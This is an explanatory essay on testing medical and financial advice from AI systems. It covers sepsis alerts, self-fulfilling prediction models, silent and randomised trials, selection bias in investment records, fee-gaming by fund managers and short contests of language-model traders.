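Doctors' reactions to the alerts may have made version 2 look better than it was. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompted both could make a patient more likely to be counted. This bias would favour version 2, because doctors saw its alerts while version 1 ran in the background. It was probably small, since sepsis rates did not change after the switch. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives. In August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1.

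### Predictions that make themselves true

A system can also improve its record by doing harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The centre predicts six-month survival from how fast each tumour grows and reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds the treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

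Suppose 500 patients have slow-growing tumours and 500 have fast-growing ones. Radiotherapy makes no difference to survival in the first group and raises it from 30% to 50% in the second.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only patients with slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Deaths within six months | 400 | 500 |
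| AUC of the prediction | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The new rule causes 100 extra deaths, and the model looks more accurate because more of the patients it predicted would die sooner now do so.

A useful model's AUC, by contrast, falls when doctors use the model to prevent what it predicts. Suppose half of 1,000 patients have a 40% risk of a complication and the other half a 10% risk, and a preventive treatment cuts the higher risk to 15%. Treating the high-risk half prevents 125 complications but lowers the AUC from 0.70 to 0.56. A hospital that judged both models by AUC would therefore keep the harmful model instead of this one.

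A calibration check would catch the radiotherapy rule at first, because the model predicted 50% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 30% of those patients survived. But if the centre then updated the model to predict 30%, it would pass the check while the extra deaths continued. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a centre previously treated everyone or no one, a model that is calibrated both before and after its introduction has changed no outcomes. Either doctors treat the same patients as before, or the patients whose treatment changed do equally well with and without treatment.

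*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could happen with ECMO, a machine that does the work of a patient's lungs. If doctors withhold ECMO from anyone with a predicted survival chance below 10%, some patients will die who might have lived, and nobody will notice if better machines later improve such patients' chances. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* adds that doctors fail to learn even when the patient would have died anyway, because they can't tell that death from a preventable one. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Those patients may be unusual, though, because their doctors had some reason to ignore the forecast.

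### Testing in stages

Researchers usually test medical AI in stages so that they can find serious faults before patients depend on it. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists six stages. The table combines the first two, which both use past data.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past data | Whether predictions match recorded outcomes | The results of care that nobody gave | Mostly the developer |
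| Silent running | Whether the system works on current patients' data | Whether clinicians would follow it, and whether that would help | The hospital, and patients whose correct warnings nobody sees |
| Supervised use | How clinicians respond, and which errors they catch | Whether patients do better than they would have without it | Clinicians, and patients whose clinicians accept bad advice |
| Randomised trial | The average effect on patients | Rare harms, and the effects of later versions | The funder, and patients in whichever group does worse |
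| Later monitoring | New faults and changes in accuracy | Whether the advice caused a change in outcomes, if every clinician gets it | The hospital, and patients harmed before anyone notices |

Running a model silently can expose a fault that tests on past data miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicted from ultrasound images which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on past images but 0.50 on new patients, because it flagged every kidney. This happened mainly because the team had trained the model on processed JPEG files, and the new images were PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85, and after retraining, the model reached about 0.91 on the next group of patients. The clinicians never saw the faulty predictions, so no infant had an operation because of them.

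But this silent trial could not show whether the operations were necessary. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the infant eventually had surgery, so a perfect score would only have meant that the model predicted the surgeons' decisions.

Patients can also lose out when an AI is tested silently. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an evaluation in Britain's National Health Service in which neither radiologists nor other clinicians could see the AI's output. If such a system detects a tumour that the radiologist has missed, the patient doesn't benefit until somebody reads the output.

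### What clinicians do with the advice

Hospitals often rely on clinicians to filter out bad advice. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two clinics in Nigeria without letting the AI affect anyone's treatment. A community health worker examined each patient and wrote a care plan, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which.

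The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. Laboratory tests gave mixed results. The model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Health workers followed about a third of them, but picked the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

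The two sets of reviewers probably disagreed because the model and the academics both depended on what the health worker had written down. A plan can fit the notes well and still be wrong if the notes omit an important symptom. Reviewing written notes is therefore a weak test of medical advice, although it is much cheaper than a second examination.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports an earlier experiment that included deliberately bad advice. In it, 457 American clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Without AI they were right 73% of the time. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while a biased one, which for example tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased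 model reduced the loss only to 9.1 points, a difference that could have been due to chance. Most clinicians did not recognise the bias from this information.

### Randomised trials

The largest trial of AI in breast cancer screening dealt with one-sided feedback by waiting for missed cancers to appear. A screening programme normally learns at once only about the women it calls back for more tests, but a missed cancer often causes symptoms before the next screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted these *interval cancers*, which are found whichever screening method missed them.

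The trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every image, or to AI-supported screening, in which the AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read each image and also marked suspicious areas. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial was designed to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. This ruled out an increase of more than 20%, but it did not show that AI support reduced interval cancers.

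Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and the same share of healthy women got a false alarm either way. According to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026), interim results had shown that AI cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. That is a clear benefit even if the number of interval cancers did not really fall.

Evidence on language models is less favourable so far. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, built a tool called AI Consult that checks clinicians' notes as they write and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports that, across nearly 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by physicians who reviewed the notes.

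Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used the tool. They randomised 103 clinical officers, who had three years of medical training, to work with or without it. They randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician might apply what they learned from the AI's advice on one patient to the next. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics, and the main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days.

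Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients treated with AI and 2.0% of those treated without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The odds that experts judged the diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when the clinician had used AI. The AI cost four US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient.

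The experts also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and found 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 195 cases, and the experts considered the clinicians' response unjustified in 716. Even if those 716 included all 195, clinicians ignored some or all of the advice in at least 521 of them, so better advice alone might not have changed the result much.

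The tool may still have a small benefit. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credited it with catching a problem in a child she would otherwise have sent home, and that a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. If the illness developed slowly, the benefit of catching it might not show up in a 14-day trial. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest effects on rare events such as deaths would take over 100,000 patients.

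By the time such a trial ends, the advisor it tested may be obsolete. This one tested GPT-4o in the spring of 2025, and OpenAI had released much stronger models before the results appeared in June 2026. A newer model might give better advice, but it could also make different mistakes, and clinicians might respond to it differently.

### When one group may do worse

Randomisation gives some patients what turns out to be the worse option. The usual justification is *equipoise*, genuine uncertainty about which option is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that equipoise depends on whether experts disagree, even if the patient's own doctor has a preference. If the evidence is balanced, joining the trial does not lower the patient's expected chance of recovery, unlike the extra tests that make exploration seem unfair. The balance can shift as results come in, so an independent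 committee often reviews them during a trial and can stop it early.

Patients still face the risk when a hospital adopts a system without a trial. The hundreds of hospitals that installed the first Epic model in effect put all their patients in one group and had no comparison group for judging whether the alerts helped.

*Adaptive trials* are designed to reduce the number of patients who get the worse treatment. Under William Thompson's 1933 bandit rule, each new patient's chance of getting a treatment equals the probability that it is the better one, given the results so far. Suppose treatment A has cured 14 of 20 patients and B has cured 10 of 20. If every cure rate was equally likely at the start, A now has about a 90% chance of being better, so the next patient has the same chance of getting A. If the true cure rates are 70% for A and 50% for B, giving each of 100 patients a 90% chance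 of getting A cures 68 on average, compared with 60 if half get each treatment.

A famous early case shows how this can harm patients. Bartlett and colleagues (1985) tested ECMO on newborns whose lungs were failing. They chose each infant's treatment by drawing a ball from an urn, which began with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional care. When an infant survived, they added a ball for the treatment it had received, and when one died, they added a ball for the other treatment. The first infant received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional care and died, which left three balls for ECMO and one for conventional care. In the end, 11 infants received ECMO and survived, and only the second infant received conventional care.

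The rule protected the infants in the trial, but many doctors would not accept a comparison with a single patient given conventional care. A British trial published in 1996 therefore assigned 185 infants to ECMO or conventional care in equal proportions. Thirty of the 93 infants assigned to ECMO died, compared with 54 of the 92 assigned to conventional care. Giving conventional care to more infants in the first trial might have prevented some of the deaths in the later one.

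Changing the odds of receiving each treatment during a trial can also create false differences. Suppose treatments A and B are equally good. In winter, 50 patients get A, 50 get B, and half of each group recovers. In summer, patients are less ill and 70% recover on either treatment, and 90 of the next 100 patients get A. In total, 63% recover on A and 53% on B. Comparing patients within each season removes the error, but it requires enough patients on B in every season.

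Adaptive rules need results that arrive quickly and often enough to guide later choices. The Swedish trial enrolled women for 20 months, while interval cancers could take two years to appear, so it could hardly have adapted to its main outcome. In Kenya, results came within 14 days, but with a failure rate of 2%, the first 1,000 patients would have produced only about 20 failures. To adapt the trial, the researchers would also have had to move clinicians between groups, and those who lost access to the AI might have remembered what they had learned from it.

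### After adoption

A system that passed its trial can get worse when the patients, equipment or software change. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study by Dolin and colleagues in which only about 9% of healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with a plan to monitor them after release.

Monitoring has to include some patients whose clinicians don't get the alerts. Otherwise, the hospital's records will look the same whether or not the alerts help. A hospital could withhold a random tenth of its alerts and compare outcomes. With 10,000 alerts a year and a death rate of about 10%, this would measure the alerts' effect on deaths to within about two percentage points, which is enough to detect a large effect but not a small one.

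Withholding alerts becomes harder once staff rely on them. Wong and colleagues could not test both Epic models silently because the hospitals depended on them for care. The best time to randomise is therefore when the alerts are first introduced. If a hospital switches them on ward by ward in random order, it can use the wards still waiting as the comparison group, and no patient loses a safeguard that was already in place.

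## Testing financial advice

Unlike most medical advice, most financial advice can be tested without acting on it, because market prices are public. The advice only has to be specific and written down beforehand. Investors still find it hard to tell good advisors from bad ones, because even an accurate record can mislead them.

### Records chosen afterwards

Suppose a swindler emails 1,024 people, telling half that the stock market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall. The swindler writes again only to the 512 who got the correct prediction, and splits them in the same way. After ten weeks, one person is left, who has seen ten correct predictions in a row. The swindler then asks this person to pay for an eleventh prediction.

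The lucky recipient has some evidence that the sender can predict the market. A guesser gets ten predictions in a row right only once in 1,024 tries, so the run multiplies the odds that the sender has this ability by 1,024. But if only one sender in a million has it, the odds are still only about 1 in 1,000. Someone who reads about the lucky recipient in an advertisement has no evidence, because the scheme produces one such person every time. Anyone who saw all 2,046 emails would find that exactly half were wrong.

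Picking out the best records misleads people even when nobody cheats. In *A Markov Test for Alpha*, Foster, Stine and Young (2011) point out that if the managers of 100 mutual funds have no skill and an analyst tests each fund at the usual 5% level, about five will appear to beat the market. They also calculate that a record as good as Berkshire Hathaway's would arise by luck less than once in 1,000. But they chose Berkshire because it was famous for its returns. If it is the best of 500 shares, the standard correction multiplies the probability by 500, to 0.475, and the record is no longer remarkable.

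A developer of AI trading strategies can make the same mistake in an afternoon. Suppose the developer tests 1,000 worthless, unrelated strategies on ten years of past prices, and in a typical year each strategy's return differs from the market's by 10 percentage points. The best strategy will seem to have beaten the market by about 10 points a year, averaged over the decade.

Language models may also remember the past data. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without showing it any data. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

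Careless dating of news has a similar effect. Wang tried a simple rule that traded on headlines about company results in 2026. The rule seemed to gain 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by date alone, which let it trade at the 4 p.m. closing price on news from that evening. When the test used the correct times, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

### Selling protection against rare events

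A manager with no skill can also build a good record by taking a small chance of a huge loss. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes a manager called Oz who raises $100 million and promises to beat one-year government bonds, which yield 4%, by at least 10 percentage points.

1. Oz sells 111 options. Each pays its buyer $1 million if an event with a 10% chance happens within the year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. At the fair price of $100,000 each, Oz collects about $11 million.
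2. He puts the whole $111 million into government bonds, so he can pay every buyer if he has to.
3. With probability 90%, the event doesn't happen. The fund is now worth $115.5 million, and Oz appears to have beaten the bonds by 11.5 points.
4. With probability 10%, it does happen. Oz pays out $111 million and his investors have $4.5 million left.

On average, the fund earns about as much as the bonds alone would have. Oz promised 14% and delivers 15.5% in a good year. His record is the reward minus the promise, so it rises by 1.5 percentage points a year until a crash lowers it by about 110.

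The manager charges 2% of the fund plus 20% of any return above 4%. He has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash, and his expected fees over that time are more than $19 million. His investors end up with about $170 million if he avoids a crash and almost nothing if he doesn't. On average they have just over $100 million, compared with $122 million if they had bought the bonds themselves.

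The same trick can imitate any level of skill. A gamble that multiplies money by 1.03 with probability 1/1.03, and otherwise loses everything, is fair. A manager who takes it every year appears to reliably beat the bonds by 3%, until the gamble fails. A manager imitating an annual advantage of α survives T years with probability (1 + α)<sup>−T</sup>.

| Advantage imitated | Not exposed after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
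|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| 3% a year | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 10% a year | 62% | 39% | 15% |

If the fee never falls below zero, an imitator therefore expects at least 74% of what a manager with a genuine 3% advantage would earn over ten years. Foster and Young show that penalties don't separate the two either. Suppose each manager must deposit $20 million and loses it if the fund crashes. The skilled manager could have earned an extra 34% on that money over ten years, or $6.9 million, so she will run the fund only if the fee exceeds that. The imitator has a 26% chance of losing the deposit and a 74% chance of collecting the fee, so he also breaks even at a fee of $6.9 million, and any deposit that deters him also deters her. This assumes that he doesn't mind risk and that she could invest her own money equally well.

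The published version, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concludes that postponing bonuses or reclaiming them after losses won't stop the imitators unless investors can also see what the manager holds. *Rewarding trading skills without inducing gambling* (Makarov and Plantin, 2015) considers managers who have skill but prefer hidden gambles that make them look better. Long-term contracts that adjust the timing of the manager's pay can deter this gambling.

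A statistical test can also allow for hidden risk. Foster and colleagues remove the market's influence from a fund's returns and compound what is left. If the manager has no skill, $1 grows to no more than $1 on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of reaching $20. This limit holds whatever options the manager trades. However, a manager with a true advantage of 3% a year would need 101 years to reach $20. Foster and colleagues shorten the wait by calculating what the fund would have earned if it had also invested borrowed money and paid for insurance against ruin.

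### How long a record has to be

Even without selection or hidden risk, luck takes a long time to average out. Let α be an advisor's true advantage per year and σ the standard deviation of its yearly return after removing the market's influence. The average over T years has a standard error of σ/√T, and the usual test requires the average to be 1.96 standard errors above zero. An advisor has an even chance of passing after

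T = (1.96 σ/α)² years.

For an 80% chance, 2.80 replaces 1.96. The AI traders that Wang studied had a standard error of about 7.2% after one year, which gives these figures:

| True advantage per year | Years for an even chance of detecting it | Years for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 199 | 407 |
| 2% | 50 | 102 |
| 5% | 8 | 16 |
| 10% | 2 | 4 |

An advisor who adds 2% a year would be very valuable, but a client might retire before being able to tell. At a typical volatility of 16% a year, and without removing the market's ups and downs, the client would need about 250 years of returns to have an even chance of detecting the extra 2%. Halving the volatility cuts the time to a quarter. Checking returns every day instead of every year hardly helps, because the average growth rate over a period depends only on where the account started and ended.

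Many separate predictions make an advisor's skill easier to detect. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. *Foresight Arena* (2026) measures a forecaster's skill by how much smaller its squared error is than the market's. Suppose the market gives each of many unrelated events a 50% chance, the advisor says 60%, and the true chance is 60%. The advisor's squared error is lower by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 per event. An even chance of detecting this advantage takes about 370 events, or about nine months at ten events a week. An 80% chance takes about 750 events. If the true chance were 55%, the advisor would do no better than the market on average by this measure, even though it correctly judged the price too low.

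### Newsletters and influencers

Investment newsletters are easy to score because their recommendations are public and dated. In *Market timing ability and volatility implied in investment newsletters' asset allocation recommendations*, Graham and Harvey (1996) studied 237 newsletter strategies from 1980 to 1992, each recommending a mix of shares and cash. The newsletters did not systematically recommend more shares before the market rose or fewer before it fell. According to Steve LeCompte, who reviews investment research, fewer than 35% beat a comparable mix of an index fund and cash, and a study by Andrew Metrick found no superior ability in newsletters that picked individual shares.

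A second study, Graham and Harvey's *Grading the Performance of Market-Timing Newsletters* (1997), covered 326 strategies and again found no skill in the group overall, but it suggested that newsletters on a hot streak might be worth following. That may be right, but luck alone produces many streaks. If all 326 strategies had made five calls by tossing a coin, about ten would have been right every time.

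Popularity on social media seems to be a poor guide to skill. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2023) scored people who gave share tips on the platform StockTwits. It classed 28% as skilled and 56% as harmful, meaning that followers would have done better to ignore them. The harmful advisors had more followers than the skilled ones, although anyone could have checked their old posts against share prices.

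### Language models that trade

Live contests between AI traders have been far too short to measure skill. In late 2025 the research firm Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies for 17 days. Alibaba's Qwen gained 22.3% (Jiemian, *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses*), while ChatGPT lost 63% (Protos, *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*). Nof1 later had eight models trade US technology shares in four two-week contests. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only six of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of their capital overall.

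The results also depend on the market. In *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models each traded with $10,000 of real money for 57 days. They lost between 16% and 31% on the prediction market Kalshi, although they could put no more than 15% of their account into any one contract. On Polymarket, a rival exchange where they could search for their own opportunities, the same models lost only 1.1% on average over a shorter period. In the *StockBench* (2025) simulation, most models beat the 0.4% return from holding shares for four months, and all the models had smaller maximum losses than that strategy.

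Wang's simulation did much more to separate skill from luck. Six small and mid-sized models traded shares in 56 large US companies through a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Wang completed 91 runs, each covering most or all of a year, and calculated each run's *alpha*, the part of its return not explained by the market or common investment styles.

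No run had a statistically significant alpha, and the average alpha was −2.3% a year. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. The models lost less than the market in 2022 mainly because they kept about half their money in cash. In 2020 they cut their shareholdings from 69% of the account at the market's peak to 14% at its lowest point, and had raised them only to 42% by the end of June, after most of the recovery.

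Five of the six models favoured shares with good news, but good news did not predict the following week's returns. When Wang gave two of the models no headlines, or headlines about the wrong companies, their results did not get measurably worse. Stronger models might do better, but someone would have to test them the same way to find out.

A trading system's high return may not come from its language model. Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside the Trading Loop* that their system's simulated account gained 34.5% in less than six months, compared with 14.4% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. But the account ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the models' analysis, and its maximum loss along the way was larger than the fund's.

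A trader can also predict well and still go broke. The investment firm Elm Wealth gave four models front pages of *The Wall Street Journal* from 15 past trading days and let them bet on how shares and bonds had moved. Each model started with an imaginary $1 million and played ten times, according to The Economist's *Why ChatGPT, Claude and finance students still struggled to profit on sharemarket*. The figures below come from Elm Wealth's *Do AIs Make Good Traders?* (2026).

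| Model | Average final wealth | Average bet on shares | Average daily return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | $2.59 million | 10.8 times its capital | 10.5% | 33.3% |
| ChatGPT | $1.47 million | 6.9 times | 3.9% | 19.4% |
| Grok | $0.97 million | 11.9 times | 4.5% | 34.8% |
| Gemini | $0.49 million | 11.7 times | 1.0% | 38.5% |

Gemini lost half its money even though its average daily return was positive. A gain of 38.5% followed by a loss of 38.5% leaves only 85% of the original sum, so large swings lose money even when they average out to zero. Claude's average bet was so large that a 9.3% move in shares the wrong way would have wiped out its account. Hong (2026) reports in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers* that Elm Wealth counted seven days since 2000 on which US shares moved by more than 9%. The models may also have remembered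 some of the days they were tested on, which would make their predictions look better than they were.

The bank in Hong's title, Scalable Capital, lets customers connect AI assistants to their accounts but requires them to approve every trade. This step lets customers stop a reckless bet, but it doesn't help them judge whether the assistant has any skill.

In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled charges that two investment advisers had made false claims about their use of AI. According to the commission, Delphia had claimed for years that it used machine learning on clients' data to guide its investments, but it could not do this, and Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial advisor. Delphia paid a penalty of $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Clients could hardly have discovered this from their returns, but a regulator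 can demand to see how a firm works. Foster and Young similarly want investors to see what a manager holds.

### When someone has to invest to find out

Large trades change the prices they depend on. In Wang's simulation, part of the cost of an order is the stock's daily volatility times the square root of the order's fraction of the day's trading. If a stock typically moves 2% a day, this adds 0.02% to the cost of an order for a ten-thousandth of the day's trading. By the same formula, an order for a quarter of the day's trading would cost an extra 1%. A tip worth 0.5% before this cost would make money for the small investor and lose it for the large one. A record on paper is therefore weak evidence of how the advice would work for a big fund, or for thousands of small investors who all follow it at once.

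Having clients can also improve an advisor's advice. In *An informational Ponzi-scheme*, Silva (2020) models an expert who has no special knowledge but hears what each client knows. In one example, a client's own information is useless alone, but combined with the previous client's it gives the right answer 75% of the time. The expert can therefore do as well as a genuine expert who is right 75% of the time, and no amount of data can distinguish the two. The clients still get good advice, but only because other clients keep consulting the expert.

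The owner of an asset with no public price, such as a house or a stake in a private company, can get an estimate of its value but learns what a buyer will pay only by trying to sell. Advice to hold the asset for another five years is even harder to test, because an owner who follows it never learns how much a sale today would have brought in.

Advice on personal planning takes the longest to test. Someone who starts following a retirement plan at 30 sees only one result, at 65, and that result also reflects decades of wages, illness and changes in the law. However, parts of the plan depend on tax rules and pension limits that anyone can look up today.

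Randall (2026) reports in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* that Saturn, a firm that sells AI tools to financial advisers, asked 18 AI models 121 questions five times each, on subjects such as mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. The models gave fully correct answers 43% of the time, but only 12% on hard questions. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 61%. Saturn has a commercial interest in showing that consumers need financial advisers, and it failed any answer that lacked even one required figure, warning or deadline. More than half of the failures were incomplete answers, and 6% were invented rules. A saver can catch an invented rule by looking it up, but is less likely to notice a missing deadline.
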